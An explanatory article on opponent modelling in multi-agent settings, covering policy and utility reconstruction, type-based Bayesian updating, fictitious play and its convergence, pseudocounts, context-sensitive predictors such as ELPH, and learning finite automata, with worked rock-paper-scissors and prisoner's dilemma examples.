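# Policy reconstruction and utility reconstruction: predicting other agents' actions from observed behaviour

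## What does it mean to reconstruct a policy or a utility function?

Policy reconstruction and utility reconstruction are two ways of predicting what another agent will do from what it has already done. In policy reconstruction, the predictor learns the rule by which the other agent picks its actions. In utility reconstruction, the predictor infers what the other agent wants and then works out which action would best serve that. Either can help when one agent's results depend on another's choices, as in a negotiation or a poker game, when a car merges into traffic, or when a robot shares a kitchen with a person. Much of the literature is called "opponent modelling" because the early work was largely about chess and other competitive games, but the methods apply to partners as well as rivals.

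A *learner* observes the *other agent* and builds a model to predict its *actions*. The learner also acts, and the two agents' actions together determine a *payoff* for each of them. The *history* is everything the learner has observed of the interaction so far. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of the field, defines a model broadly as a function that takes in some portion of the history and returns a prediction about the other agent. When the prediction concerns actions, the learner estimates P(a | H), the probability that the other agent takes action a after history H.

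### Policies, utilities and best responses

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough to show all the basic definitions. A win pays 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0, so the learner's payoffs look like this (the other agent gets the same numbers with the sign reversed):

| Learner plays | Other plays rock | Other plays paper | Other plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0 | −1 |
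| Scissors | −1 | 1 | 0 |

A *policy*, which game theorists call a strategy, is a rule that assigns a probability to each action based on the history or the present situation. In rock-paper-scissors, "always rock" is a policy, and so is "each move with probability one third". A policy can also react to what has happened. *Multiagent Learning*, a set of tutorial slides by Albrecht and Stone (2017), gives the example of a player who tallies the opponent's last five moves and plays whatever does best against those frequencies. If the five moves were three rocks, one paper and one scissors, this player chooses paper.

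A *utility function* assigns numbers to outcomes or actions, with higher numbers for those the agent prefers. Game theorists often use "payoff" and "utility" for the same thing, and the two are the same in the table above. For prediction, it helps to distinguish the payoff, which is set by the rules of the game, from the utility function, which describes what the agent wants. For example, a father playing against a four-year-old may well prefer to lose, even though winning has the higher payoff.

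A *best response* is the action or policy with the highest expected payoff against a given policy of the other agent. Suppose the other agent plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. Paper then earns an average of 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.25 per round. Rock earns 0 and scissors −0.25, so paper is the best response. In a *Nash equilibrium*, every agent's policy is a best response to the policies of the others, so no agent gains by switching alone. Rock-paper-scissors has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players choose uniformly at random and expect to earn 0 (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

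An agent that models its opponent can earn more than one that plays the equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, the uniform policy cannot lose on average, but it also earns an average of 0 against the rock-heavy player, while always playing paper would earn a quarter of a point per round. Nashed and Zilberstein (2022), in *A Survey on Opponent Modeling in Adversarial Domains*, write that researchers so universally expect the opponent to be exploitable that they rarely state it. They cite evidence that human players of rock-paper-scissors do leave exploitable patterns, which their human opponents fail to pick up. Between partners, modelling can help an agent choose among equilibria. If two agents each earn 10 for choosing the same one of two options and nothing otherwise, "both choose A" and "both choose B" are both equilibria. Equilibrium theory alone does not settle which one the partner has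 in mind, but the partner's past behaviour might.

Predicting an opponent well and earning a good payoff are different achievements. *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) tests language models in a two-action game of hide-and-seek and separates the steps from history to forecast, from forecast to best response, and from best response to action and payoff. Training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on labelled moves raised its payoffs against the opponent used in training, but its forecasts on recorded games had a mean squared error of 0.131, worse than the 0.052 from always guessing 50%. Giving a larger model, GPT-5.4, the opponent's true beliefs raised the share of its decisions that matched the best action from 66.7% to 96.3%. Asking it to work out and report those beliefs itself did not reliably improve its forecasts. In these tests, the hard part was getting from the history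 to the forecast, which is the step that both policy and utility reconstruction address.

### Two procedures

Policy reconstruction goes straight from actions to actions:

1. The learner records what the other agent did and in what situation.
2. The learner picks a form for the rule (a table of frequencies, a small automaton, a neural network) and adjusts it until it reproduces the recorded choices.
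3. The learner feeds in the present situation and reads off the probability of each action.

Policy reconstruction is ordinary supervised learning, with situations as inputs and actions as labels. Albrecht and Stone note that the designer must decide which elements of the history to use and how to map them to predictions.

Utility reconstruction takes a detour through preferences:

1. The learner records the same choices, along with the options that were open to the other agent.
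2. The learner looks for a utility function under which those choices make sense.
3. The learner takes the other agent's position and finds the action that maximises this function.
4. That action is the prediction.

Albrecht and Stone classify utility reconstruction as a form of policy reconstruction, which is reasonable because it also ends in a prediction of actions. Utility reconstruction adds the assumption that the other agent is rational, meaning that it acts to get what it prefers. If the agent is assumed to be perfectly rational, one mistake can rule out its true utility function. Many methods therefore use a softer rule such as logit choice, in which better actions are exponentially more likely but mistakes still occur.

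The third step, taking the other agent's position, also requires the learner to adopt that agent's beliefs as well as its preferences. In rock-paper-scissors, the learner can usually guess the other agent's utility function before the first round, since most people want to win. But that guess is almost useless for predicting moves, because the best move for a player who wants to win depends on what that player expects the learner to do. Against a uniformly random learner, every policy is equally good. A record of the other agent's past moves is probably more useful here.

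### The commuter

Other cases favour utilities. Suppose a commuter has taken the 8:05 train on forty working days in a row. A policy model fitted to those mornings assigns a probability close to 1 to the commuter taking the 8:05 tomorrow, and that prediction is very likely right. A utility model reaches the same prediction less directly: the commuter wants to be at work by nine and dislikes changing trains, and the 8:05 satisfies both preferences.

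Then the railway cancels the 8:05. The policy model has no record of a morning without that train. A policy could include a rule for this case ("if there is no 8:05, take the 8:20"), but the forty observations fit "take the bus" or "go home" just as well. With a utility model, the learner can rank the remaining options. If the 7:50 involves a change and the 8:20 arrives at ten past nine, the prediction depends on how much the commuter minds changing compared with being late. Forty identical mornings may not be enough to estimate that, but the utility model at least gives the learner a way to derive a prediction from such an estimate.

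One reasonable objection is that commuters may not be weighing anything. In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that much everyday behaviour follows scripts, such as waiting for the green light and then going. An observer can predict what someone will do at a crosswalk without knowing where that person is headed. If the commuter walks to platform 2 out of habit, an elaborate theory of preferences describes weighing that never happened, and the plain policy model is more accurate and needs less computation. Which kind of model is better thus depends partly on the other agent and partly on whether tomorrow resembles the days in the record.

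### Choosing from a strategy library

Learning a policy from scratch can take many observations. A shortcut is to start with a *strategy library*, a fixed set of candidate policies, and work out which one the other agent is using. Researchers call each candidate a *type* and call the approach *type-based reasoning*. The types may come from an expert, earlier encounters with other agents, or a program that generates them for the task.

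The learner gives each type a starting weight, the prior, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule:

P(type | H) ∝ P(H | type) × P(type)

After each new action, the learner multiplies each type's weight by the probability that type assigned to the action, then rescales the weights so they sum to 1.

Take a library of three types for rock-paper-scissors. The first plays rock with probability 0.6 and the other moves with 0.2 each. The second is uniform. The third, a "climber", plays the move that beats its own previous move with probability 0.8, and each of the others with 0.1. The learner starts with equal weights. The other agent's last move was rock, and now it plays paper:

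| Type | Weight before | Probability of paper | Product | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-lover | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.067 | 0.15 |
| Uniform | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.111 | 0.25 |
| Climber | 0.333 | 0.800 | 0.267 | 0.60 |

For the next round, the learner averages the types' predictions using the new weights. Scissors gets 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.333 + 0.60 × 0.8, or about 0.59. Rock gets 0.23 and paper 0.17. The best response is rock, with an expected payoff of 0.42. If the opponent then plays scissors, the climber's weight rises to 0.81. The learner reaches this weight after only two observations, which is faster than it could learn the opponent's policy from scratch.

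The library has to contain the other agent's type, or one close to it. The weights always sum to 1, so they can concentrate on the least bad type without any sign that all the types are wrong. Albrecht and colleagues give a more extreme example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting although both would do better if both cooperated. Two learners each believe that the other either always cooperates or cooperates until someone defects. With a weight of 0.8 on the first type, each learner calculates that defecting pays, and both defect in round one. Both types gave that action zero probability, so applying Bayes' rule means dividing zero by zero. But Albrecht and Stone describe experiments in which agents hunted a prey together on a grid, and the learner did well with teammates outside its library as long as the library held sufficiently similar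 ones.

Jha and colleagues use a language model to generate the library of candidate policies from the observed behaviour. The model writes many short Python programs that might explain that behaviour. Each program outputs one action per situation. The method gives that action probability 1 − ε and spreads the small remainder ε over the other actions, so a single unexpected action doesn't rule a program out. Bayes' rule then weights the programs by how well they predict the observed actions. In one household simulation, a robot picks up a toy, which fits both a program for tidying the bedroom and one for carrying toys to the living-room chairs. Once the robot puts the toy on a chair, the weight shifts to the second program. Across two simulated environments, the method was up to 50% more accurate than competing methods, including direct imitation and goal inference, and it predicted human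 players about as well as other humans did.

### What separates the methods

Methods differ largely in what they assume about the other agent. Some assume that it chooses deterministically, always taking the same action after the same history. This makes learning much easier, because a single observation shows what the agent will do after a given history, but it does not allow for bluffs or mistakes. Of the 29 lines of work on policy reconstruction that the survey tabulates, 17 allow for random choices.

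Only three of the 29 allow for behaviour that changes over time, and Albrecht and Stone note that the meaning of such change varies across the literature. For example, the player who responds to the opponent's last five moves follows a fixed rule, but a learner who only tallies that player's moves will see their frequencies drift. If the learner also looks at its own last five moves, it will see an agent that is fixed and entirely predictable.

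Accurate prediction therefore depends heavily on the *context*, the part of the history or situation that the learner conditions on. Many methods assume that the learner knows which factors drive the other agent's decisions. If the commuter drives to work on rainy days and the learner doesn't record the weather, the commuter's choices will look random, and more data of the same kind will not help.

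The learner may also see only part of what happens. In chess the whole board is visible, but in poker the other agent acts on cards that the learner cannot see, and in robot soccer the learner may have to infer even the action, such as a pass, from the movement of the ball. Eight of the 29 entries deal with partial observation. When there are several other agents, it also matters whether they choose independently or follow a joint plan. When the learner is inferring preferences, it matters whether goals are shared or opposed, because the same action can indicate different things in each case.

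The survey sorts the whole field into seven families, of which the first two are the ones described above:

| Family | What the model delivers | A typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Policy reconstruction, including utility reconstruction | Action probabilities from a fitted model | May need many observations |
| Type-based reasoning | Action probabilities from known types | Misleads if no type fits |
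| Classification | A label or number, such as "aggressive" | Hard to update during play |
| Plan recognition | The goal and some of the next steps | Plan libraries are laborious and may have gaps |
| Recursive reasoning | The next action, by simulating "I think that you think" | Heavy computation; presumes rationality |
| Graphical models | Action probabilities from a diagram of beliefs and preferences | Scales badly to long sequences of decisions |
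| Group modelling | The joint action or plan of a team | Members' choices depend on one another |

The classic example of policy reconstruction is *fictitious play*, which George Brown published in 1951. Each player assumes the other chooses actions with fixed probabilities, estimates these from how often the other has chosen each action, and plays a best response. Brown wanted to compute the equilibria of games, and predicting the other player was only a step in the calculation.

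## How do counts of past actions become a prediction?

Fictitious play needs very little arithmetic. If the other agent has played 60 rocks, 30 papers and 10 scissors, the learner predicts rock with probability 0.6 and plays paper, for an expected payoff of 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 per round.

This works well against an agent that draws its moves from fixed probabilities. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. If the true probability of rock is 0.6, the estimate is typically off by about 0.05 after 100 rounds and by 0.005 after 10,000. But when two fictitious players face each other, each keeps changing its play in response to the other while assuming that the other's probabilities are fixed.

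### When two fictitious players meet

Wang (2025), in *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play*, gives the sequence of moves for rock-paper-scissors. If both players break ties in favour of rock over paper and paper over scissors, they always make the same move as each other, playing one rock, three papers, five scissors, seven rocks, nine papers, and so on. After 900 rounds, each has played 280 rocks, 300 papers and 320 scissors, which is close to the equilibrium of one third each. Both then play rock 61 times in a row, while each player's forecast of rock rises only from 31% to 35%. Predicting "the same as last time" would have been right in 60 of those 61 rounds.

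When theorists say that fictitious play converges, they mean that the players' *average* play approaches an equilibrium, which can happen even if forecasts of the next move stay bad forever.

Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages converge in every two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. It took much longer to work out how fast they converge. The usual measure is the *duality gap*, the total that the two players could gain per round if each switched to a best response against the other's average play. It is zero exactly when the averages form an equilibrium. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the gap is about 0.044 after 900 rounds and shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, where t is the number of rounds. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the gap shrinks at least this fast in all zero-sum games.

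In some games, the gap shrinks more slowly than in rock-paper-scissors. Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, found a slower case, but only by breaking ties between equally good actions in the least helpful way. Wang then built a ten-action game with no ties after the opening move in which the gap shrinks only as t^(−1/3). Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, gave a computer-checked proof that for every whole number k from 2 upwards, there is a game with (k + 1)² − 5 actions per player in which the gap shrinks as t^(−1/k). With k = 4, which takes 20 actions per player, cutting the gap to a tenth requires 10,000 times as many rounds, compared with 100 times as many in rock-paper-scissors.

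These slow games are elaborate constructions, and Daskalakis and Pan's simulations with random payoffs suggested Karlin's faster rate. So a learner probably won't meet the worst case by chance, but there is no general guarantee of speed.

Outside zero-sum games, the averages may not converge. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, notes that they do converge when each player has two actions, and in most two-player games where one player has two actions and the other has more. In 1964, Lloyd Shapley found a game with three actions per player in which they do not. *Fictitious Play in 3×3 Games* (2009) describes player A as wanting to copy player B, and B as wanting to be one step ahead of A.

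The failure is easy to reproduce by hand. Each player chooses action 1, 2 or 3, with 1 following 3. A scores a point for matching B's action, and B scores a point for playing the action that follows A's. Both start with action 1, then respond to the action the other has played most often, keeping their current action when the counts are tied. B switches to 2 in the second round, and A switches to 2 two rounds later. Both play 2 for four rounds, until B moves to 3. The next four pairs of actions last 7, 12, 19 and 29 rounds. In the last of these, both players are back on action 1, and the cycle then repeats with each pair lasting longer.

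In rock-paper-scissors, each run is two rounds longer than the previous one, so each run becomes a negligible share of the history. In Shapley's game, each step of the six-step cycle eventually lasts about one and a half times as long as the one before, so the latest step always makes up roughly a third of the history and the averages keep swinging. The game's only equilibrium is to play all three actions equally often, but according to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026), play that starts near it spirals away into the cycle. *Fictitious Play in 3×3 Games* shows that changing the payoffs a little can also produce chaotic play.

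In anticipatory fictitious play, a recent variant listed in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* (2026), each player responds to the opponent's past moves plus the move the opponent would make next under ordinary fictitious play.

### Pseudocounts

Raw frequencies are also unreliable in the first few rounds. If the other agent plays rock in round one, rock gets a probability of 1 and every other action gets 0, so a learner that uses these probabilities will treat paper and scissors as impossible in round two.

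The standard remedy is to start each action with a *pseudocount*, an imaginary observation made before play begins. If α(a) is the pseudocount for action a, and c(a) is the number of times the other agent has actually played it, the prediction is

P(a) = (c(a) + α(a)) / (total of all counts and pseudocounts)

Suppose the learner starts with one pseudocount for each move and then sees six rocks, three papers and one scissors. The totals are 7, 4 and 2, so the predicted probabilities are 7/13, 4/13 and 2/13. Paper has an expected payoff of 7/13 − 2/13 = 5/13 per round, or about 0.38. Rock has 2/13 − 4/13 = −2/13 and scissors 4/13 − 7/13 = −3/13, so the learner plays paper. It would also choose paper using raw frequencies, but it would then expect a payoff of 0.5, which is a very confident estimate for only ten rounds of data.

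Pseudocounts may look like a fudge, but they follow from Bayes' rule. The learner is uncertain which fixed policy the other agent uses, and a *Dirichlet distribution* expresses that uncertainty. It gives each possible policy (p₁, p₂, p₃) a density proportional to

p₁^(α₁−1) × p₂^(α₂−1) × p₃^(α₃−1)

With every α equal to 1, the exponents are all zero, so every policy is equally plausible at first. When the other agent plays rock, Bayes' rule multiplies each policy's density by the probability it gives to rock. This raises one exponent by 1, so the learner only has to add 1 to rock's count. Averaging rock's probability over all policies then gives rock's count divided by the total. In effect, the learner is doing type-based reasoning with a strategy library that contains every fixed policy.

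The Dirichlet distribution also shows how unsure the learner should be. After the ten rounds above, rock's probability has a mean of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.13. After 1,000 rounds in the same proportions, the mean would be 0.60 and the standard deviation 0.015. But the learner needs only the mean probabilities to choose its next move, because the expected payoff of one round depends only on them.

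Larger pseudocounts make the learner's predictions change more slowly. With ten for each move instead of one, the same ten rounds give 16/40, 13/40 and 11/40, and paper's expected payoff drops to 0.125. The starting values can also differ between moves. Albrecht and Stone describe a poker program that starts from the probabilities in an equilibrium and shifts them towards what the opponent actually does. This is a sensible default because the program treats the opponent as competent until there is evidence otherwise.

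### Why context matters

Now suppose that the other agent always plays the move that would have beaten the learner's *last* move. If the learner has been playing at random, a tidy record of 30 rounds could look like this:

| Learner's previous move | Other plays rock | Other plays paper | Other plays scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Paper | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Scissors | 10 | 0 | 0 |
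| All rounds together | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If a learner keeps only the bottom row, the agent seems to play each move a third of the time, with no pattern to exploit. With a separate tally for each of its own previous moves, the learner can predict every move the agent makes. Even with one pseudocount per cell, it gives paper a probability of 11/13, or 85%, after its own rock. It should then play scissors, then paper, then rock, and it will win every round.

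A learner that keeps using plain counts does worse than break even here. Once it starts best-responding to its tallies, it is no longer playing at random, and after a few opening rounds it falls into a fixed pattern of three scissors, three papers and three rocks. It wins the first round of each three and loses the next two, averaging −1/3 per round. Fictitious play therefore loses indefinitely to an agent that follows a one-line rule and doesn't model anything.

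Separate tallies of this kind are called *conditional action frequencies*. Albrecht and Stone mention versions that condition on the learner's own action, on a computer user's previous command, or on the last few moves of all the agents. Predicting people may well require something similar. *Deviation from Nash mixed equilibrium in repeated rock–scissors–paper reflect individual traits* describes human play with rules that link the next move to one fact about the previous round, such as "upgrade after a win", which means switching to the move that beats one's own last move.

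The designer rarely knows in advance which facts matter, but conditioning on all of them splits the record into so many contexts that most contain few or no observations. In a two-player game with three moves each, a round has nine possible outcomes, so the last five rounds alone give 9⁵ = 59,049 contexts. Several researchers have therefore tried to learn from the data which facts to condition on.

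### Keeping the patterns that predict with confidence

*Rapid On-line Temporal Sequence Prediction by an Adaptive Agent* (Jensen, Boley and colleagues, 2005) begins with the sequence A B A C A B A C A. A learner that looks only at the last symbol will predict B and C with equal probability, while one that looks at the last two will predict B with certainty. But the useful clue might equally be the symbol four steps back, and the symbols in between irrelevant. The paper's algorithm, ELPH, therefore considers every subset of the last seven observations (127 without the empty one).

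To compare subsets, it uses *entropy*, which measures how uncertain a prediction is:

H = −Σ p(a) × log₂ p(a)

The sum runs over the possible next events, and the result is in bits. A certain prediction has an entropy of 0, a fair coin has 1 bit, and three equally likely moves have 1.58. ELPH then works as follows:

1. After each event, the program takes the seven observations that came before it and forms all 127 patterns, such as "A two steps ago, anything one step ago".
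2. For each pattern it adds one to the count of the event that followed.
3. It deletes any pattern whose counts have an entropy above a threshold.
4. To predict, it finds the stored patterns that match the present situation, picks the one with the lowest entropy, and predicts that pattern's most frequent successor.

A pattern seen only once has an entropy of zero, because it has had only one successor. To stop such patterns from always ranking first, Jensen and colleagues add one imaginary observation of "something else" when ranking them. A pattern seen once then scores 1 bit, while a pattern that has had the same successor nine times out of nine scores 0.47 bits. In their worked example, the stream A B A C A B A D with a memory of two, the pattern "A one step ago" has led to B, C and D once each. Its plain entropy is 1.58 bits, so it is a candidate for deletion. The pattern "A two steps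 ago" has led to A three times out of three, so it is kept.

The tests of ELPH used artificial sequences of 1,000 events with five symbols. When the source stayed the same throughout, ELPH matched a simple learner that conditions on the last symbol, provided the sequence was nearly deterministic or nearly random. Between those extremes, ELPH did somewhat worse because it discarded useful information. It did better than the simple learner when the source kept switching between two nearly deterministic rules. With seven observations of memory, ELPH got more than 90% of its predictions right once each rule lasted about 15 steps or more. The simple learner did poorly, and a learner that used all seven observations as one long context also did worse than ELPH. ELPH adapts because the old patterns start to fail after a switch, which raises their entropy, and ELPH then deletes them.

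Jensen and colleagues also had the program play rock-paper-scissors against people. It ran two copies of ELPH, one on the person's moves and one on its own, and used whichever prediction was more certain. In the match they present as typical, it pulled ahead after 35 to 40 plays. They report "surprising success" in the other matches but give no totals, so the evidence is encouraging but not strong.

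Using low entropy as the test of a good context raises a more basic worry. Suppose an agent ignores history and plays rock with probability 0.6 and the other moves with probability 0.2 each. The right model of this agent has an entropy of 1.37 bits. ELPH would delete that model at the 1-bit threshold used in the switching tests, even though a learner who knew it could earn 0.4 per round by playing paper. Some patterns will also look reliable by luck. If the opponent moves at random, any pattern that has come up three times has a one in nine chance of having been followed by the same move each time, and there are up to 127 patterns. Although ELPH is good at finding regular habits quickly, it is a poor fit for an agent with a steady but modest bias.

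### Keeping the shortest memory that is enough

Chakraborty and Stone (2013), in *Multiagent learning in the presence of memory-bounded agents*, look for agreement between models instead. They assume the other agent has a *bounded memory*: the probabilities of its next action depend only on the last K rounds. Tit-for-tat, which repeats the opponent's last move in the prisoner's dilemma, has K = 1. They see no way to avoid some such limit. If the agent's behaviour depended on the entire history, the learner would see each history only once and could learn nothing from it.

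The learner isn't given K, only an upper limit K_max. It keeps a separate model for each memory length from 0 to K_max, and a model makes no prediction for a context until that context has occurred a set number of times. The learner then compares each model with the next longer one and records the largest difference between their predicted probabilities in any context. If the true memory is two rounds, the models for two, three and four rounds should differ only by chance, but the one-round and two-round models should differ by more. The learner picks the shortest memory length for which this difference, and the difference at every longer length, is small enough to be noise.

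"Small enough" has an exact meaning. For memory lengths k and k + 1, the threshold is

σ(k) = √(ln(2(K_max + 1)|A|N(k)/δ) / 2m(k)) + the same term for k + 1

where |A| is the number of actions, N(k) the number of contexts of length k, m(k) the number of observations required in each, and δ the accepted chance of error. Take the agent that always beats the learner's last move, with K_max = 1, 100 observations per context and δ = 0.2. The threshold comes to 0.32. The memoryless model gives paper a probability of about one third after the learner's rock, and the one-round model gives it 1. The difference of 0.67 is well over the threshold, so the learner correctly settles on a memory of one round. But an agent whose probabilities shift by only 0.15 depending on the last round would pass for memoryless, even with 100 observations of every context.

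If an agent plays rock 60% of the time regardless of history, all the models agree apart from noise, and Chakraborty and Stone's learner keeps the shortest one, which gives rock a probability of about 0.6. However, the learner can only use unbroken stretches of recent history as contexts. If only the fourth-last round matters, it needs data on every combination of the last four rounds, whereas ELPH can find a pattern that uses that round alone.

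They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, a learner that has seen every context of the *true* length often enough selects a model that is no longer than necessary and as accurate as required. They also prove that its payoff gets close to that of a best response in a number of rounds that grows with the number of contexts of length K, not K_max. An earlier algorithm, PCM(A), needed more rounds because it had to fill in all the contexts of the maximum length. The number of contexts still grows exponentially with K.

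The tests used a prisoner's dilemma with three players and K_max = 10, which allows 8¹⁰, or about a billion, different ten-round histories. In one version, the other two players defected if the learner had defected in any of the last five rounds, and otherwise cooperated. The learner found the right memory length in about 2,000 rounds and was playing almost optimally by 20,000. In another version, each of the other players followed this rule only half the time and otherwise moved at random, and the learner needed about 30,000 rounds. PCM(A) and another competing algorithm, Awesome, did much worse in both versions.

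The guarantees don't cover these runs because Chakraborty and Stone required only 20 observations per context, having found the number the proofs need "prohibitively high", and left out the extra exploration that the proofs rely on. The results show that the idea works on two kinds of opponent with much less data than the theory requires, but 20,000 rounds is a very long game. A person who knew to check whether the learner had defected in the last five rounds would need only two contexts.

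### Forgetting old observations

All these tallies weight early and recent observations equally. If the other agent's policy drifts, the early observations become misleading. For example, if the agent plays one policy for 1,000 rounds and then changes, it takes another 1,000 rounds before half of the learner's data comes from the new policy.

If the other agent's policy changes over time, a crude fix is to count only its actions in the last w rounds. Rădulescu, Verstraeten and colleagues (2020), in *Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games*, calculate frequencies over a window in which both agents keep their policies fixed, so that the counts never mix two policies. Another fix, which Albrecht and Stone report from a poker program, is to gradually reduce the weight of old observations. Before adding each new observation, the learner multiplies all its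 counts by a discount factor λ slightly below 1. An observation from n rounds ago then has a weight of λⁿ.

The price is precision. Since old observations keep fading, the learner never accumulates more than a limited amount of evidence, however long it plays. In the long run its estimates are as noisy as plain frequencies from (1 + λ)/(1 − λ) observations. The table shows what this means against a fixed agent that plays rock with probability 0.6:

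| Discount factor λ | Rounds until half the weight is on a new policy | Equivalent number of observations | Typical error in the estimate for rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 19 | 0.11 |
| 0.95 | 14 | 39 | 0.08 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 199 | 0.03 |
| 1 (no discounting), after 1,000 rounds | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.015 |

Whether that error matters depends on the opponent. Against this one, the learner keeps choosing paper unless its estimate for rock falls to about one third. At λ = 0.95, that would take an error more than three times the typical size, so the noise is nearly harmless. But if the opponent instead plays rock 36% of the time and the other moves 32% each, paper's true advantage is 0.04 per round, while the typical error in the learner's estimate of that advantage is about 0.13. The learner will then often pick the wrong move, and playing longer won't help. A learner without discounting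 would come to choose paper reliably, but only after several thousand rounds.

An observer should also check whether the policy is drifting at all. In the match between two fictitious players, an observer who discounts at 0.9 gives rock a probability of 90% only after 22 rounds of the long run of rocks. By round 900, an observer who conditions on the previous move has seen rock follow rock 270 times out of 280, so it gives another rock a probability of 96% as soon as the first rock of the run appears.

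## How can a policy model cover situations it has not seen?

A table of counts has no data on how an agent acts in a context that has never come up. If the learner starts with one pseudocount per action, it assigns every action the same probability in a new context, which in rock-paper-scissors means one third for each move. More data will improve its predictions only if the same contexts recur.

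In chess, a policy model can meet unfamiliar situations within a single game. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) counts how often moves follow short sequences of earlier moves, with separate counts for seven levels of skill. The model's accuracy drops around the 50th half-move (a half-move is one player's turn), probably in part because most games have moved past the common openings by then.

Any prediction for a new context therefore rests on an assumption about which old contexts it resembles, and in what respect.

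### Similar cases

The simplest assumption is that the other agent does similar things in similar situations. In *case-based reasoning*, the learner stores each situation it has seen, called a case, along with the action the other agent took. When a new situation comes up, the learner measures its distance from every stored case and gives the nearer ones more weight. Albrecht and Stone describe a version that also favours recent cases, to allow for changing behaviour. One simple way to combine the two is

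weight of a case = λ^age / (1 + distance)

where λ is the discount factor for old observations. The predicted probability of an action is the total weight of the cases in which the agent took it, divided by the total weight of all the cases.

Suppose a commuter drives when it rains and otherwise takes the train. The learner doesn't know this rule, but it has recorded the temperature and the rain on four mornings. Friday is wet and 17 °C. The learner measures distance by adding the difference in degrees to the difference in rain, with wet as 1 and dry as 0. The last two columns show the results when it multiplies the rain difference by 20. In both versions λ is 0.9, and Thursday has an age of 0.

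| Day | Weather | Commuter took | Distance from Friday | Weight | Distance, rain × 20 | Weight, rain × 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 8 °C, wet | Car | 9 | 0.073 | 9 | 0.073 |
| Tuesday | 16 °C, dry | Train | 2 | 0.270 | 21 | 0.037 |
| Wednesday | 18 °C, dry | Train | 2 | 0.300 | 21 | 0.041 |
| Thursday | 10 °C, wet | Car | 7 | 0.125 | 7 | 0.125 |

The first measure gives the train 74%, because Tuesday and Wednesday were nearly as warm as Friday and a one-degree difference counts as much as the difference between a dry day and a downpour. The second measure gives the car 72%.

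The learner could try to choose the measure from the data by hiding each recorded day in turn and predicting it from the other three. But both measures get all four days right, because every wet day in the record was also cold. The learner cannot tell whether rain or cold matters to the commuter until it sees a warm wet day or a cold dry one.

Albrecht and Stone describe a method by Steffens that sets the weights using outside knowledge, namely the other agent's goal and a network showing which attributes are relevant to which sub-goals. If the learner knows that the commuter wants to arrive dry, it can give rain a large weight from the start.

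### Finite automata

Predicting from similar situations works less well when the other agent's actions depend on something it remembers. For example, a player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma might forgive the learner's first defection but defect forever after the second. After fifty rounds of mutual cooperation, the recent rounds look the same whether or not the learner has defected once before, but the player's response to another defection will be different.

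A *finite automaton* can represent this player. It has a fixed number of internal states, each with an action, and after every round it moves to a state that depends on the learner's last move. The forgiving player needs three states: no defections so far, one, and two or more. *Learn your opponent's strategy (in polynomial time)!* (Mor, Goldman and Rosenschein, 1996) shows that tit-for-tat needs only two, one for each move the learner may have made last.

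Carmel and Markovitch (1996), in *Learning Models of Intelligent Agents*, proposed inferring the other agent's automaton from its play. The method, as Albrecht and Stone summarise it, looks for the smallest automaton that fits:

1. The learner keeps an automaton that reproduces every action the other agent has taken so far.
2. After each new action, it checks whether the automaton would have predicted that action.
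3. If not, it revises the automaton, adding states and transitions where it needs them.
4. It works out a best response to the current automaton.

Here is a short game against tit-for-tat, where C stands for cooperating and D for defecting:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner | C | C | D | D | C | C |
| Other agent | C | C | C | D | D | C |

After three rounds, an automaton with a single state, "always cooperate", fits every observed action. The defection in round 4 contradicts it. A single state has only one action, so the learner adds a second state in which the other agent defects. The record already fixes the two transitions from the cooperating state. C leads back to it (rounds 1 and 2), and D leads to the defecting state (round 3).

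The other two transitions are still unknown, so the other agent might defect forever or forgive after one round. Round 5 shows that a further D keeps it in the defecting state, and round 6 shows that C returns it to the cooperating state. The model is now complete and gives a prediction after a history of any length. By contrast, a table of counts for the last five rounds would have 4⁵ = 1,024 contexts to fill.

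If the learner had kept defecting after round 4, it could never have told tit-for-tat from an agent that never cooperates again after a defection. In *Exploration and Adaptation in Multiagent Systems*, Carmel and Markovitch (1997) therefore added deliberate exploration, which significantly improved their learner's results. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the learner did better than agents that didn't adapt and agents that used reinforcement learning (learning from payoffs by trial and error).

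*Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) agrees that the method needs much less data than Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, but doubts that it suits opponents who are also learning. An automaton can in principle represent a learning rule, but it may need a huge number of states. The method also treats every action as intended, so if tit-for-tat defects once by accident, the learner has to add states to explain it. Albrecht and Stone mention a later method that uses probabilistic automata instead.

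### Why the smallest automaton is hard to find

The learner has to work out which rounds the other agent played in the same state. Two rounds cannot share a state if the agent acted differently in them, or if the same later moves by the learner led to different responses. This resembles colouring a graph with as few colours as possible, where linked points must have different colours. In the tit-for-tat game above, rounds 1, 2, 3 and 6 get one colour and rounds 4 and 5 get another.

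Graph colouring is *NP-complete*. No known method solves such problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size, and a fast method for one would give a fast method for all. E. Mark Gold and Dana Angluin each showed in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a set of observations is at least as hard.

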